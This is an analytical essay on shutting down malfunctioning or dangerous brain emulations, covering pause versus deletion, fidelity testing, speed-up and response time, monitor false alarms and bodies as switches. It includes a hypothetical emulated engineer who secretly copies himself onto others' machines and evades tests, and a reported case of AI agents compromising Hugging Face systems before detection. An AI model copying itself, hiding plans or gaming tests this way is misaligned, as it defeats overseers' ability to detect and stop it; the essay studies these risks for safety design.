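# Shutting down a brain emulation that malfunctions or becomes dangerous

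## What a brain emulation is and what switching it off can mean

A brain emulation is a computer program that models a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. If it works, it has the memories, habits and aims of the donor, the person whose brain was modeled. Because it is a program, its operators can also store, copy, speed up or stop it. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but researchers have treated the idea as a serious engineering prospect since at least 2008, partly for its uses in neuroscience and medicine and partly because an emulated person might do harm or come to harm.

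One proposed safeguard is a kill switch, which is any mechanism that lets someone other than the emulation stop it. The switch might be in a robotic body that the emulation controls, or in the computers that run it. The keyholder is whoever has the authority and the means to use the switch. Stopping an emulation can be harder than cutting the power to a computer, because an emulation has several parts in several places, and stopping one need not stop the others.

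### How an emulation would be built

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the founding document of the field. It draws on a two-day workshop held in 2007 to set out what an emulation would require, and it divides the task into scanning, interpretation and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each one. The workshop's participants broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Software then builds a model by tracing the cells and their connections through the images and estimating how each one responds to signals. A computer runs the model, calculating the activity of the whole brain in small time steps. The builders need to know what the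 parts are and how each affects its neighbours, but not why the brain is arranged as it is, so they could have a working emulation and still be unable to explain what it does.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a strict definition, which turns out to be useful for thinking about shutdown. At any moment *t* the brain is in some state, x(t). A rule *f* takes that state together with the incoming signals *I* and produces the next state:

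x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second function, O(t) = g(x(t)), turns the state into output, such as commands to muscles. A program that only reproduces the output is a simulation. An emulation must also follow the same rule *f* as the brain, though it may encode the state differently. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation would have the memory or would report that it had none.

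The rule stays the same from step to step, but the state keeps changing and holds everything the emulation has experienced or learnt since the scan. A saved state is a file that records the state at one moment, and a running copy is an instance that a computer is currently executing.

Even a very good emulation will not do exactly what the donor would have done. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors must be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that its behaviour stays within the range of what the donor might have done. Two copies started from the same saved state will also soon differ from each other, even if neither is faulty.

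The model also needs a body and surroundings. Both can be virtual, or the emulation can control a robotic body through an interface that translates nerve signals into movement and sensor readings into nerve signals. The computers can be outside that body and in different buildings. The fastest signals take about a millisecond to cross a human brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom take this as the greatest distance between processors that adds no delay at the brain's natural speed. They surround the whole system with a layer of supervising software that allocates computing power, collects diagnostic information and makes backups. They call this layer the "exoself", after a term used by the novelist Greg Egan.

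An emulation involves scan data, a model, a changing state, a body, an environment and the computers that run it. If those computers are general-purpose, the model and its state will also run on other machines of the same kind.

### How far the science has come

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of brain emulation as of September 2025, when they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on it. Complete wiring diagrams at the level of single synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, existed only for small animals, with about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and several for the adult fruit fly. Researchers had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the reconstructions. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample was also about a cubic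 millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

A wiring diagram does not show how the cells behave, so researchers must also record living brains. No one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The best recordings covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the worm's nervous system, and were mostly too slow to detect individual nerve impulses.

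Simulated worms with simulated bodies reproduced basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain correctly predicted how certain circuits act in feeding and grooming. Other groups had run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, using simplified neurons to test whether computing at that scale was feasible. These networks did not model any particular person's brain, because no human wiring diagram exists.

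Sandberg and Bostrom argued that how much warning society gets depends on which technology matures last. If it is computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals will appear one after another, and society will have time to adapt. If it is scanning or interpretation, the step from simple to complex brains could be sudden, because enough computing power will already be available. Zanichelli and colleagues report serious hardware limits at the mammalian scale, in memory and in the links between processors, but they consider the shortage of data more fundamental, and nobody can yet reliably infer how a cell functions from its structure. This evidence favours the sudden scenario, though not decisively. In that scenario, a kill switch for human emulations would have had little testing on mouse emulations first.

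### Four acts that go by one name

"Shutting down" an emulation can mean disabling its body, pausing it, cutting its power without saving, or deleting it. These have different consequences, and a kill switch seems simple largely because people don't distinguish between them.

Disabling the body means switching off its motors and sensors, or breaking their link to the host hardware. The emulation loses only the ability to act through that body. Its brain model keeps running, it keeps its memories, and the operators can undo the change by restoring the link. Disabling the body may still cause harm. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. For an emulation, those would be days as it experiences them. At a speed-up of 100, it experiences 100 seconds for each second of ordinary time, so three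 days pass in about 43 minutes.

When an operator pauses an emulation, the host hardware stops updating its state *x* and keeps the latest version. The emulation loses no memories, but the world changes while it is paused. When resumed, it would continue from the same thought and might learn of the gap only from a clock. An operator can reverse a pause as long as the saved state, the model and a machine that can run them still exist. A pause destroys no information, though people may still disagree about whether it is a kind of death.

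Cutting the power without saving destroys some of the emulation's experience. Its current state is held in working memory, which is erased when the power stops, so the operators can only go back to the last saved state. The experience lost is the time since that save multiplied by the speed-up. With hourly backups and a speed-up of 100, up to a hundred hours could be lost, or just over four days. At a speed-up of 1,000, it could be almost six weeks. Restarting from the backup would not recover that experience, because the new running copy would diverge from the old one. The operators could replay what happened only if they had a log of every input and every random number.

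Deletion destroys the running copy and every saved state from which anyone could resume it. This permanently erases the emulation's memories and any other changes since the scan. If the scan data survive, engineers could rebuild the emulation as the donor was when scanned, with the donor's memories but none that the emulation formed later. If a keyholder deletes an emulation because the donor's character makes it dangerous, someone could therefore recreate the danger as long as the scan data exist.

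Of the four, pausing and deletion are the proper functions of a kill switch. Disabling the body does not stop the emulation. The effect of a power cut depends on the backups, and the person who cuts the power may not know whether any exist. With a recent saved state, the cut amounts to a pause with some memory loss, and with none it amounts to a deletion.

### Malfunction and danger

A keyholder might want to stop an emulation because it is malfunctioning or because it is dangerous, and it can easily be one without the other. An emulation malfunctions when it works differently from the way the donor's healthy brain would. The cause can be damage in the scan, a wrong estimate in the model or a computing fault. By this definition, an accurate copy of a diseased brain also malfunctions. An emulation is dangerous when it is likely to harm others.

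The first is a retired teacher. The builders of her emulation misjudged how one class of her neurons responds to a neuromodulator, a chemical that adjusts nerve cell activity. When the emulation starts, she does not recognise the room, loses track of every sentence and reports severe pain. She controls nothing outside the room and threatens nobody. Such an error is easy to imagine. Sandberg and Bostrom count more than 200 known neuromodulators, with effects on mood, consciousness, learning and perception, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that current brain models still largely omit neuromodulation.

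The second is a network engineer. A company runs an accurate emulation of him at 100 times human speed to look after its computer systems. The emulation is lucid and in good spirits, and he has decided to use his access to take over other people's machines and run copies of himself on them. He is working as an accurate emulation should, since the donor would have done the same with the same access and the same amount of time.

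The same act has different effects in the two cases. A pause suits the teacher well because it ends her pain at once, as far as anyone can tell, and lets the builders correct the model. Deleting her would destroy someone they might have repaired, and disabling her body would leave her confused and in pain, with less contact than before. Disabling the engineer's body would make little difference if he works through a network connection. A pause stops the running copy that the company knows about. A power cut also stops it, but may erase the best record of what he has done.

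Some emulations would be both malfunctioning and dangerous. At a workshop in 2019, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations concerned with the risks of AI, raised the possibility of highly capable emulations that are not quite human and gain an advantage from the loss of some human quality. A keyholder may also have a reason to switch off an emulation that is neither malfunctioning nor dangerous. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on choosing the first donor, raises the question of whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working on its assigned project because it no longer sees the value. That emulation is only disobedient, but a switch built for the engineer would stop it too.

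### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a kill switch is harder to trace to a particular text than emulation itself. A limited search of the emulation literature found much about control, but no full proposal specifying how a kill switch would work, who would control it and when it could be used. Such a proposal may well exist. The closest texts mostly discuss the concern behind the kill switch but propose other remedies.

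Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop set aside ethics and social consequences, and the security functions they list for the exoself, such as firewalls, encryption and error detection, mainly protect the emulation. Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, comes closest to describing a control mechanism. She points out that someone could save an emulation at a good moment and "reboot from disk" when it begins to feel differently. Operators could also test a person repeatedly from the same starting state, then place copies in narrow, predictable roles. They would stop running copies as a matter of routine, not as an emergency measure. Salamon compares the result to a panopticon, a prison built for constant surveillance, and allows that moral objections might rule it out.

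The worry about a dangerous emulation is most explicit at the 2019 workshop, which the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation research, held online that March. According to Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the foundation's chairman Randal Koene opened by asking whether emulation would ease the risks of advanced AI or add to them, for instance if a single bad actor became an emulation and gained overwhelming power. Wiley's summary does not mention a kill switch. The organisers were unsure how the danger would arise. In its programme, *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety* (2019), Carboncopies noted that people sometimes urge caution because an emulation might become a "runaway AI", and complained that they do not spell out the scenario. The complaint has some force against the idea that an emulation would rapidly redesign itself, since Salamon also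 thinks a brain is badly organised for that, but less against the case of the engineer, who needs only copies, speed and a password.

Five years later, Carboncopies published *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* (Wong, 2024), which argues that an emulated wrongdoer would need a long time to do serious damage, would probably lose interest, and would face a justice system in the meantime. It also argues that copies would add cost without adding intelligence, and that a determined offender would give himself away by buying hardware and drawing unusual amounts of power. Most of this depends on the emulation running at something like human speed. Wong grants that nobody knows how a large speed-up would affect a mind, and relies on boredom to limit the speed-up, which is a guess about ordinary donors, not determined ones. The point about power consumption is better, but it concerns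 only detection, and somebody would still have to stop the emulation.

Concern for emulations like the teacher has a separate history. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report on a meeting of thirty researchers near Oxford in May 2023, lists failed uploads, security holes that expose private thoughts, and the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the main ethical concerns. These are risks to the emulation itself, and someone could misuse an off switch as part of the mistreatment.

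People writing about AI, which is a different kind of system, have examined the off switch more closely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. An off switch works well on a known machine, but relying on one assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse. Much the same conditions apply to emulations. The teacher's case meets them as soon as somebody notices the state she is in. The engineer's case may meet none of them if his employer suspects nothing, his copies are already running on other people's machines, and the company's own systems would go down without him.

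## Noticing in time that something is wrong

A kill switch helps only if the keyholder knows when to use it. Anyone who talks to the teacher can tell that something is wrong, but the network engineer may give no sign until he starts taking over other people's machines. Research on checking emulations mostly concerns faults like the teacher's, because it focuses on whether an emulation matches the brain it came from.

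Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose measuring how closely an emulation matches the original brain, which they call "fidelity", with a set of tests of neural activity and behaviour. The tests are mainly meant to help builders decide how much biological detail a model needs, but operators could also repeat them while an emulation runs to detect changes. There is no agreement yet on which tests to include. Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main challenges, even for the worms, fish and flies that it can partly model today.

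### Checking neural activity

Neurons communicate by brief electrical impulses called spikes. Linssen and Koene list ways to compare the spikes in an emulation with those in a brain: how often the cells fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how closely the activity of different cells is correlated, whether groups of cells fire in step, and how the network responds to a stimulus. No single measure is enough for a system with so many changing parts, so each would contribute to an overall score.

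Some computing faults would show up this way. If a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons begin to fire in unison, and this false synchrony fades as the steps get smaller. An operator who suspects the problem can run the same saved state again with smaller steps and compare the results. Linssen and Koene recommend such comparisons between versions of a model, which require no biological brain. But they would not help the teacher, because both versions would contain her builders' mistake.

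To find that mistake from her neural activity, the operators would need recordings of the teacher's own brain made before she died, because scanning destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that single-cell recordings in humans come only from clinical settings and cover very small volumes. In every species they survey, the longest recordings cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. At best, the operators could compare the emulation with a few hours of recordings from a few small patches of her brain and with typical values from other people, so they could miss a fault outside those patches.

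They could also miss a lost memory. Linssen and Koene cite a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checking suggested that some synapses were missing. They point out that similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort memories. The emulation's firing patterns might still look normal, because nobody can yet, in general, tell what spikes mean.

### Checking behaviour

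Psychologists already use most of the behavioural tests. In the Stroop test, the subject sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. In the N-back test, the subject follows a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Other tests cover planning, language, movement and the understanding of other people. Linssen and Koene would add questions about the donor's personal memories and tests of their professional skills.

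The operators would compare the emulation's test results with the donor's own scores rather than simply look for high scores. If the donor had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too, and fluent reading would be a sign of error. However, an accurate copy of a diseased brain would pass these tests, even though it malfunctions by the standard of the donor's healthy brain. To detect an illness that the donor already had, the operators would need scores from before the illness or from healthy people.

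Operators can restart an emulation from the same saved state before each test, so its scores don't improve with practice as a human volunteer's would. The scores will still vary because brains are noisy, but after enough runs the operators can check whether the donor's score falls within the emulation's normal range.

Behavioural tests will miss a skill nobody tests, a memory nobody asks about, and pain the emulation hides or cannot express. Subjects may also pretend to be better or worse than they are. Linssen and Koene reply that designers can build in checks for exaggeration and inconsistent answers. These checks should work against careless subjects, but a subject who plans its lies can keep its answers consistent.

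Some real changes in an emulation will not be faults. Linssen and Koene expect that the experience of leaving a biological body could alter someone's personality, desires and goals. They therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately after the emulation starts, before it adapts. This would give later tests a cleaner baseline for comparison, although the baseline would include any fault present from the start. They consider even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity.

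### Change over long running times

People's values change as they get older, so an emulation whose values never changed would be faulty. But when the donor is no longer alive for comparison, it is hard to tell changes the donor would have gone through from those caused by an error.

A high speed-up makes problems much harder to notice in time. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation tested once a month experiences about 83 years between tests. By the third test it has lived longer than any human, and no psychologist knows what normal development looks like at that age. Small errors also have time to accumulate. Linssen and Koene warn that a long run at too low a fidelity could damage the model. A slight bias in how synapses strengthen might be undetectable in the first week but serious after fifty years.

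Operators may still have an earlier copy of the emulation to compare with the current one. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. Operators could start an old copy, ask it and the current one the same questions, and measure the difference. They should use the original copy as well as last month's, since small changes could pass every monthly comparison yet add up to a very different character.

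The comparison would show how much the emulation had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was bad, since an emulation that had become kinder would also have drifted. Restarting from an earlier state, as Salamon suggested, would undo the drift but also erase everything the emulation had learnt since.

A population's values can also drift when no individual changes much. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of the engineer, keeps the ten that finish the most work, copies those, and repeats the process many times. It may end up with workers who care about little except work, even though nobody has edited a brain. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues that similar competition could favour groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, and that such groups could override human values. Maria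 Avramidou of the University of Oxford was more hopeful in a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024). She argued that emulations should start with human values and that later drift depends on their environment, which people can shape. If she is right, operators should monitor which copies get more running time and why, because testing each copy against its own recent past could miss the trend.

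### Why harmful plans can pass every test

A fidelity test checks whether the emulation behaves as the donor would. The emulated engineer passes, because his neural spikes, memory, reasoning and sense of humour all match the donor's. The donor was capable of planning a theft, so if the emulation were not, that would be evidence that his builders had made a mistake.

High fidelity does not guarantee that an emulation is safe, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. A table in Foresight Institute's report lists "solves alignment" as a benefit of high-fidelity emulation, because accurately emulated humans are aligned with humans. Alignment is the problem of making an artificial system's aims agree with those of people, and emulated humans would solve it only to the extent that humans are aligned with one another. Salamon told her audience that emulations would have our values, but she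 added that this had its downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

The donor's good record would be weak evidence in any case. The engineer may never have stolen anything, but he also never had a hundred hours to think for every hour that passed in his employer's office. Operators could test copies of the emulation in staged situations, with what looks like an unguarded password, and restart them each time. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the emulation is dangerous on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, the operators would therefore need about 30,000 staged days without an incident, or 82 years of the emulation's experience. The copies would also have to never suspect a test, and a network engineer is quite likely to suspect one.

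The alternative is to read the plan directly from his brain. Linssen and Koene discuss this as a threat to privacy, since an emulation's operators have access to all its neural activity, and an outsider with advanced decoding tools could reach its memories and mental states comparatively easily. Such tools would make a much better alarm than any fidelity test. But nobody can yet decode spikes in general, and emulations could well arrive before anyone can. Even a good decoder would have to distinguish an intention from a passing thought, since many people imagine crimes they never commit.

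Until then, the practical approach is to watch what the emulated engineer does, such as which files he opens and which machines he contacts. This can reveal his plan only once he has begun to act on it, so the operators have to respond quickly.

### How much can happen before anyone responds

Let *T* be the time from the first detectable sign of trouble until the emulation stops. It includes noticing the sign, deciding what to do and acting. If the speed-up is *s*, the emulation experiences

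*s* × *T*

in the meantime. Ten minutes would be a fast response for most organisations. At a speed-up of 1,000, it gives the emulation 10,000 minutes, or about seven days.

| Time to notice, decide and act | Experienced at human speed | Experienced at a speed-up of 100 | Experienced at a speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | about 17 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | about 17 hours | about 7 days |
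| 1 day | 1 day | 100 days | about 2.7 years |
| 9 days | 9 days | about 2.5 years | about 25 years |

The last row comes from a real case involving AI agents, not emulations. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents it was testing compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July. Its staff had investigated an alert about an earlier test run on 27 June but had not stopped the run.

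A fast emulation can do less than the formula suggests, because the rest of the world does not speed up with it. At a speed-up of 1,000, the engineer waits a week for a file that takes ten minutes to download. Salamon likewise says that computers would seem slower to an emulation. The engineer gains time to read, plan and write programs, but the network is no faster and people take as long as ever to answer his messages. The formula is accurate, however, for how long a confused emulation in pain would suffer. If the teacher ran at that speed, a ten-minute delay would mean a week of suffering.

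### Running emulations slowly

The most direct remedy is to limit the speed-up. Let *H* be the subjective time an emulation needs to go from the first detectable sign of trouble to serious harm. If the operators' response time is *T*, they can stop it in time only if the speed-up *s* is less than *H*/*T*. If the engineer needs 40 hours and his employer can respond within ten minutes, the limit is 240 times human speed. If the employer needs a day, the limit is about 1.7 times human speed. If the employer needs nine days, the engineer would have to run at less than a fifth of human speed. Nobody knows *H*, and it would depend on the emulation's skills and access, so a cautious operator would stay well below the calculated limit.

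Slowing an emulation is technically easy. Linssen and Koene consider it almost trivial to run one at any speed, given enough computing power. Hanson estimates that the hardware cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of subjective thought would then cost about the same at any of these speeds.

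The main drawback of limiting an emulation's speed is delay. A task that takes the emulation a year of its own time is finished in under nine hours at a speed-up of 1,000, but takes a year at human speed. Linssen and Koene expect faster emulations to have an advantage in business and trading, so a company that slows its own could lose customers to one that does not. Countries face the same pressure. In Salamon's example, a project four years ahead of its rivals could use a speed-up of 1,000 to turn its lead into four thousand years of work on safety. A strict speed limit would rule out that extra work, and a project that feared its rivals would be tempted to break the limit.

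A limit on speed also does little without a limit on the number of copies. If cost is proportional to speed, the money that runs one engineer at 1,000 times human speed could run a thousand copies of him at human speed. In ten minutes, the copies would have the same seven days of experience between them. Each would have only ten minutes to think, so they could not complete a long chain of reasoning as quickly, but they could search a thousand systems for a weak password at once.

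For work that needs only thought, operators could keep much of the benefit of high speed by varying it. An emulation designing a bridge with no outside connection could run fast, then slow to human speed before anyone gives it access to a network. This would not help with an emulation like the engineer, whose job is to look after a network.

### False alarms and automatic switches

The other way to keep *s* × *T* small is to reduce *T*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents. For emulations, a fast detector would not be enough. If software notices a problem in one second but a person takes ten minutes to decide what to do, the emulation still has its seven days. Reducing *T* by much requires software to make the decision too, and then the software's mistakes matter a great deal.

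Suppose that an emulation becomes dangerous on 1 day in 10,000. A monitor detects 99 per cent of the dangerous days and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million days there will be:

- 100 dangerous days, of which the monitor detects 99
- 999,900 safe days, on which it raises 9,999 false alarms

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real. The monitor is right on 99 per cent of days, but safe days are so much more common than dangerous ones that about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the error rate on safe days from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

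The result depends on how common the problem is. If instead one in ten newly built emulations had a serious fault, and a test for such faults were equally accurate, about 92 per cent of its alarms would be real. Operators should therefore take an alarm during an emulation's first hours much more seriously than the same alarm after years of normal work. This would help in the teacher's case, but the danger in the engineer's case is rare.

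Operators can reduce false alarms by following each alarm with a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about half of the alarms it confirms are real. A third such test raises this to about 99 per cent, although the three together miss about 3 per cent of the dangerous days. In practice the errors would probably be related, because an unusual but innocent project could set off all three tests and a clever deception could get past them all.

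Running an emulation faster can also produce more false alarms. If the monitor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm for each day the emulation experiences, an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would cause about ten false alarms per ordinary day of running. If staff paused it for an hour to investigate each one, the emulation would be paused more than a quarter of the time. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also stop investigating them properly.

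Automatic deletion is therefore ruled out, because it would destroy about a hundred harmless emulations for every dangerous one. An automatic pause is easier to defend. A paused emulation experiences nothing and cannot act, so the investigators can take an hour or a week. A mistaken pause still interrupts the emulation's life and work, and it could be dangerous if the emulation is running a hospital's computers. With the figures above, there are 101 false alarms for each real one, so automatic pausing is worthwhile only if pausing a dangerous emulation prevents, on average, more than 101 times the harm that a mistaken pause causes. That is plausible for an emulation with access to many other people's machines. It would be better to have the monitor call a person if the emulation writes poetry on an isolated computer.

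## The body as the switch

A living brain loses consciousness within seconds if its blood supply stops. The body supplies it with oxygen, sugar and sensory information, and is its only means of acting. Builders could try to build the same dependence into an emulation. If the emulation can run, perceive and act only through one body, anyone who disables that body also stops the emulation.

Using the body as the switch has advantages. A body is in one place, and people can see what it is doing. A bystander could use the switch without understanding the emulation, much as a factory worker can hit the emergency stop on a lathe. A body also moves no faster than its motors allow, however quickly the emulation thinks, so people nearby have more time to react.

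However, a biological body does two jobs, and emulation separates them. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, distinguish the body that hosts the brain, feeding and protecting it, from the body that carries signals between the brain and the world. An emulation's host is a computer, which needs electricity instead of oxygen and can be in a different city from the body that carries its signals. Whether the body works as a switch depends mainly on whether the builders make one body do both jobs.

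### A robot with its computers elsewhere

Suppose the emulated network engineer runs in a data centre and controls a robot that replaces cables in his employer's office. Interface software passes the robot's sensor readings to him and his commands to the robot. If a colleague presses the stop button, the robot's motors and sensors shut off. This is enough when the danger is that the robot will hit someone.

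The emulation itself keeps running, and he still has any network connection that does not pass through the robot. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that designers could easily feed sights and sounds from outside straight into the emulation's body model. If the engineer's employer has given him a screen and keyboard in this way, he can break into other people's machines without the robot.

Linssen and Lemmens see this separation as a benefit. A person who controls a robot from a safe place survives if the robot is destroyed, and the software can re-route the signals to a different body at any time. This protects an emulation from accidents such as car crashes, but it also means that a stop button on the robot would not shut down a dangerous emulation.

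A keyholder could also jam the radio link, which helps if the robot is dangerous to approach. This works only if the robot is built to stop when it loses the signal. A robot that continues with its last command could be more dangerous than one under the emulation's control.

Using the body as the switch suits slow emulations better than fast ones. For an emulation running 100 times faster than a human brain, a half-second arm movement lasts 50 seconds. According to Linssen and Lemmens, delay especially damages the sense of being present in a remote body. A fast emulation would probably spend most of its time in a simulated body, where a robot's stop button would have no effect.

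### A simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom divide a fully virtual emulation into three programs. The brain emulator computes the brain's activity. The body simulator turns motor signals into movements and sends sensations back, and the environment simulator calculates how those movements affect the surroundings. The body simulator must also supply the brain's chemical environment, including nutrients, hormones, salt levels and dissolved gases. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of compounds in the human body at about 2,000 to 2,500. Their levels mostly change no faster than once a second, so simulating them would be fairly simple compared with simulating the brain.

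A keyholder who stops the body simulator does not stop the emulation. In the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the body supplies the input *I*. Without the body, *I* falls to zero or stays at its last value, but the host hardware continues to calculate *f*. Modelled neurons run on the computer's power supply, so they fail without sugar, as real neurons do, only if the builders included that effect in *f*.

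The designers of a brain emulation may well simulate blood sugar, since low blood sugar affects how real people think. The keyholder could then lower the simulated level until the emulation lost consciousness. But an accurate model would reproduce the distress and perhaps the brain damage too, and any state saved afterwards would contain that damage. Pausing the emulation avoids both problems. A keyholder who can reach the body simulator can normally also reach the brain emulator running beside it, so there is no reason to use the crueller method.

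If a thief copies the emulation, the thief can give the copy another body, and the keyholder can reach neither program. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers already give brain models a body using open-source software for modelling muscles and skeletons, and fast physics engines first developed for robotics. The stolen copy would fail only if it needed a signal from the original body that nobody else could reproduce. Such a signal would be a form of lock, and it would work equally well without a body.

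### Whether an emulation needs a body

Researchers disagree about whether an emulation needs a body, and about how closely that body must resemble the donor's.

Linssen and Lemmens argue that even an uploaded person would need a body, though not necessarily a human one, because no clear line divides controlling a body from thinking. Large parts of the brain's surface are laid out as maps of the skin, the muscles and the visual field. Similar maps appear in frontal areas involved in planning and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Early visual areas also help with imagination and attention, while the cerebellum, long known for its role in movement, contributes to language and emotion. Linssen and Lemmens also cite language, arguing that we say prices "go up" partly because we watched water rise in a cup as children.

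The anatomy suggests only that thought depends on the parts of the *brain* that deal with the body, which an accurate emulation would have. People whose spinal cord has been severed at the neck also keep those parts, and they can still think without most of the body's signals. However, they can still see, hear and feel their faces, so the comparison with an emulation is limited.

Zanichelli and colleagues also present the case for the more demanding view that an emulation needs something close to the donor's own body. People learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight, and some of that learning is in the spinal cord. Hormones and metabolism affect mood and drives, so an emulation with different body chemistry might have a different temperament. Against this view, people lose limbs and organs, or receive artificial replacements for parts of the ear or eye, without becoming someone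 else. Their long-term memories and personality appear to be in the brain, while hormonal states are temporary. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question open and hope that better simulations will settle it.

Recent work on flies gives some support to the view that bodies matter. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in June 2026, of the fly's whole nervous system. In it, many local circuits share control of behaviour. But those circuits consist of neurons, so builders could scan them along with the brain. In humans this would add very little work. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the spinal cord at 13.5 million, about one for every ten thousand in the brain.

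If a mind depends on its body, builders can emulate both. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a philosophical paper on whether simulations could be conscious, accepts that a mind may depend on its body and surroundings, and says that the simulation must then include them. This would make an emulation harder to build, but once somebody had built one, others could copy the simulated body along with the brain.

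An emulation that needs a body to stay healthy may still be able to do harm without one. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can achieve its goals in a purely digital environment without any intuition for the physical world. The paper is about AI, but the point applies to the engineer, whose job and crime both take place on a network.

### Replacement bodies

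Even an emulation that needs a body may be able to use a different one if the keyholder disables the first. The link between brain and body is software, and work on simulated flies suggests that engineers can rewrite it freely.

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, to a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensations to the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Some of these neurons control turning and others control speed, which the company compares to a car's steering wheel and pedals. Separate programs work out how to move the legs. Eon's engineers chose many of the connections by hand and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out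 of a fly's brain. They acknowledge that hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) attached a simulated fly body to the wiring of a different animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs. Readings from 148 sensors in the fly body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The researchers then trained a separate neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked realistically.

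The researchers built it as a warning and call the result biologically meaningless. They say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the trained converter. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga makes a similar point about Eon's model, suggesting that any random network connected to the body in the same way might make it walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

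Neither model is an emulation, so we can't learn from them how a human mind would cope with an unfamiliar body. They are better evidence about the interface between brain and body. Eon used a body made by another group, and Brunton and colleagues made a body respond to a brain that had never had legs. An outsider who obtained a human emulation could try to connect it to a replacement body in the same way, and that body would only have to be good enough for the outsider's purposes.

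The change could still be unpleasant and slow. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain emulation connected to a generic spinal cord might need months of its own time to regain control, and its body would be practically paralysed until then. If the emulation and its new body both run at 100 times normal speed, three months of its time pass in less than 22 hours. That delay is useful if the emulation is dangerous, but it disables the emulation only temporarily.

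Other changes of body might be much quicker. Linssen and Lemmens describe people who see through the camera of a robot that they control. They soon feel as if they are where the robot is, and if someone holds it over a cliff, their skin reacts as though they were in danger. The illusion breaks down when signals arrive late or when sight and touch disagree. An emulation might also struggle to adapt to the body of a snake or a crow, because the human nervous system lacks the circuits for slithering and flying. A replacement with two arms and two eyes should be much easier to adapt to, and the engineer doesn't need the arms.

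### Thinking without a body

If nobody supplies a replacement, the emulation can still think, though it can no longer act. The engineer could keep improving his plan and carry it out when his employer reconnects him. Isolation might eventually leave him too confused to do that, but a keyholder should not count on it, and deliberately driving someone to confusion would be hard to justify as a safety measure.

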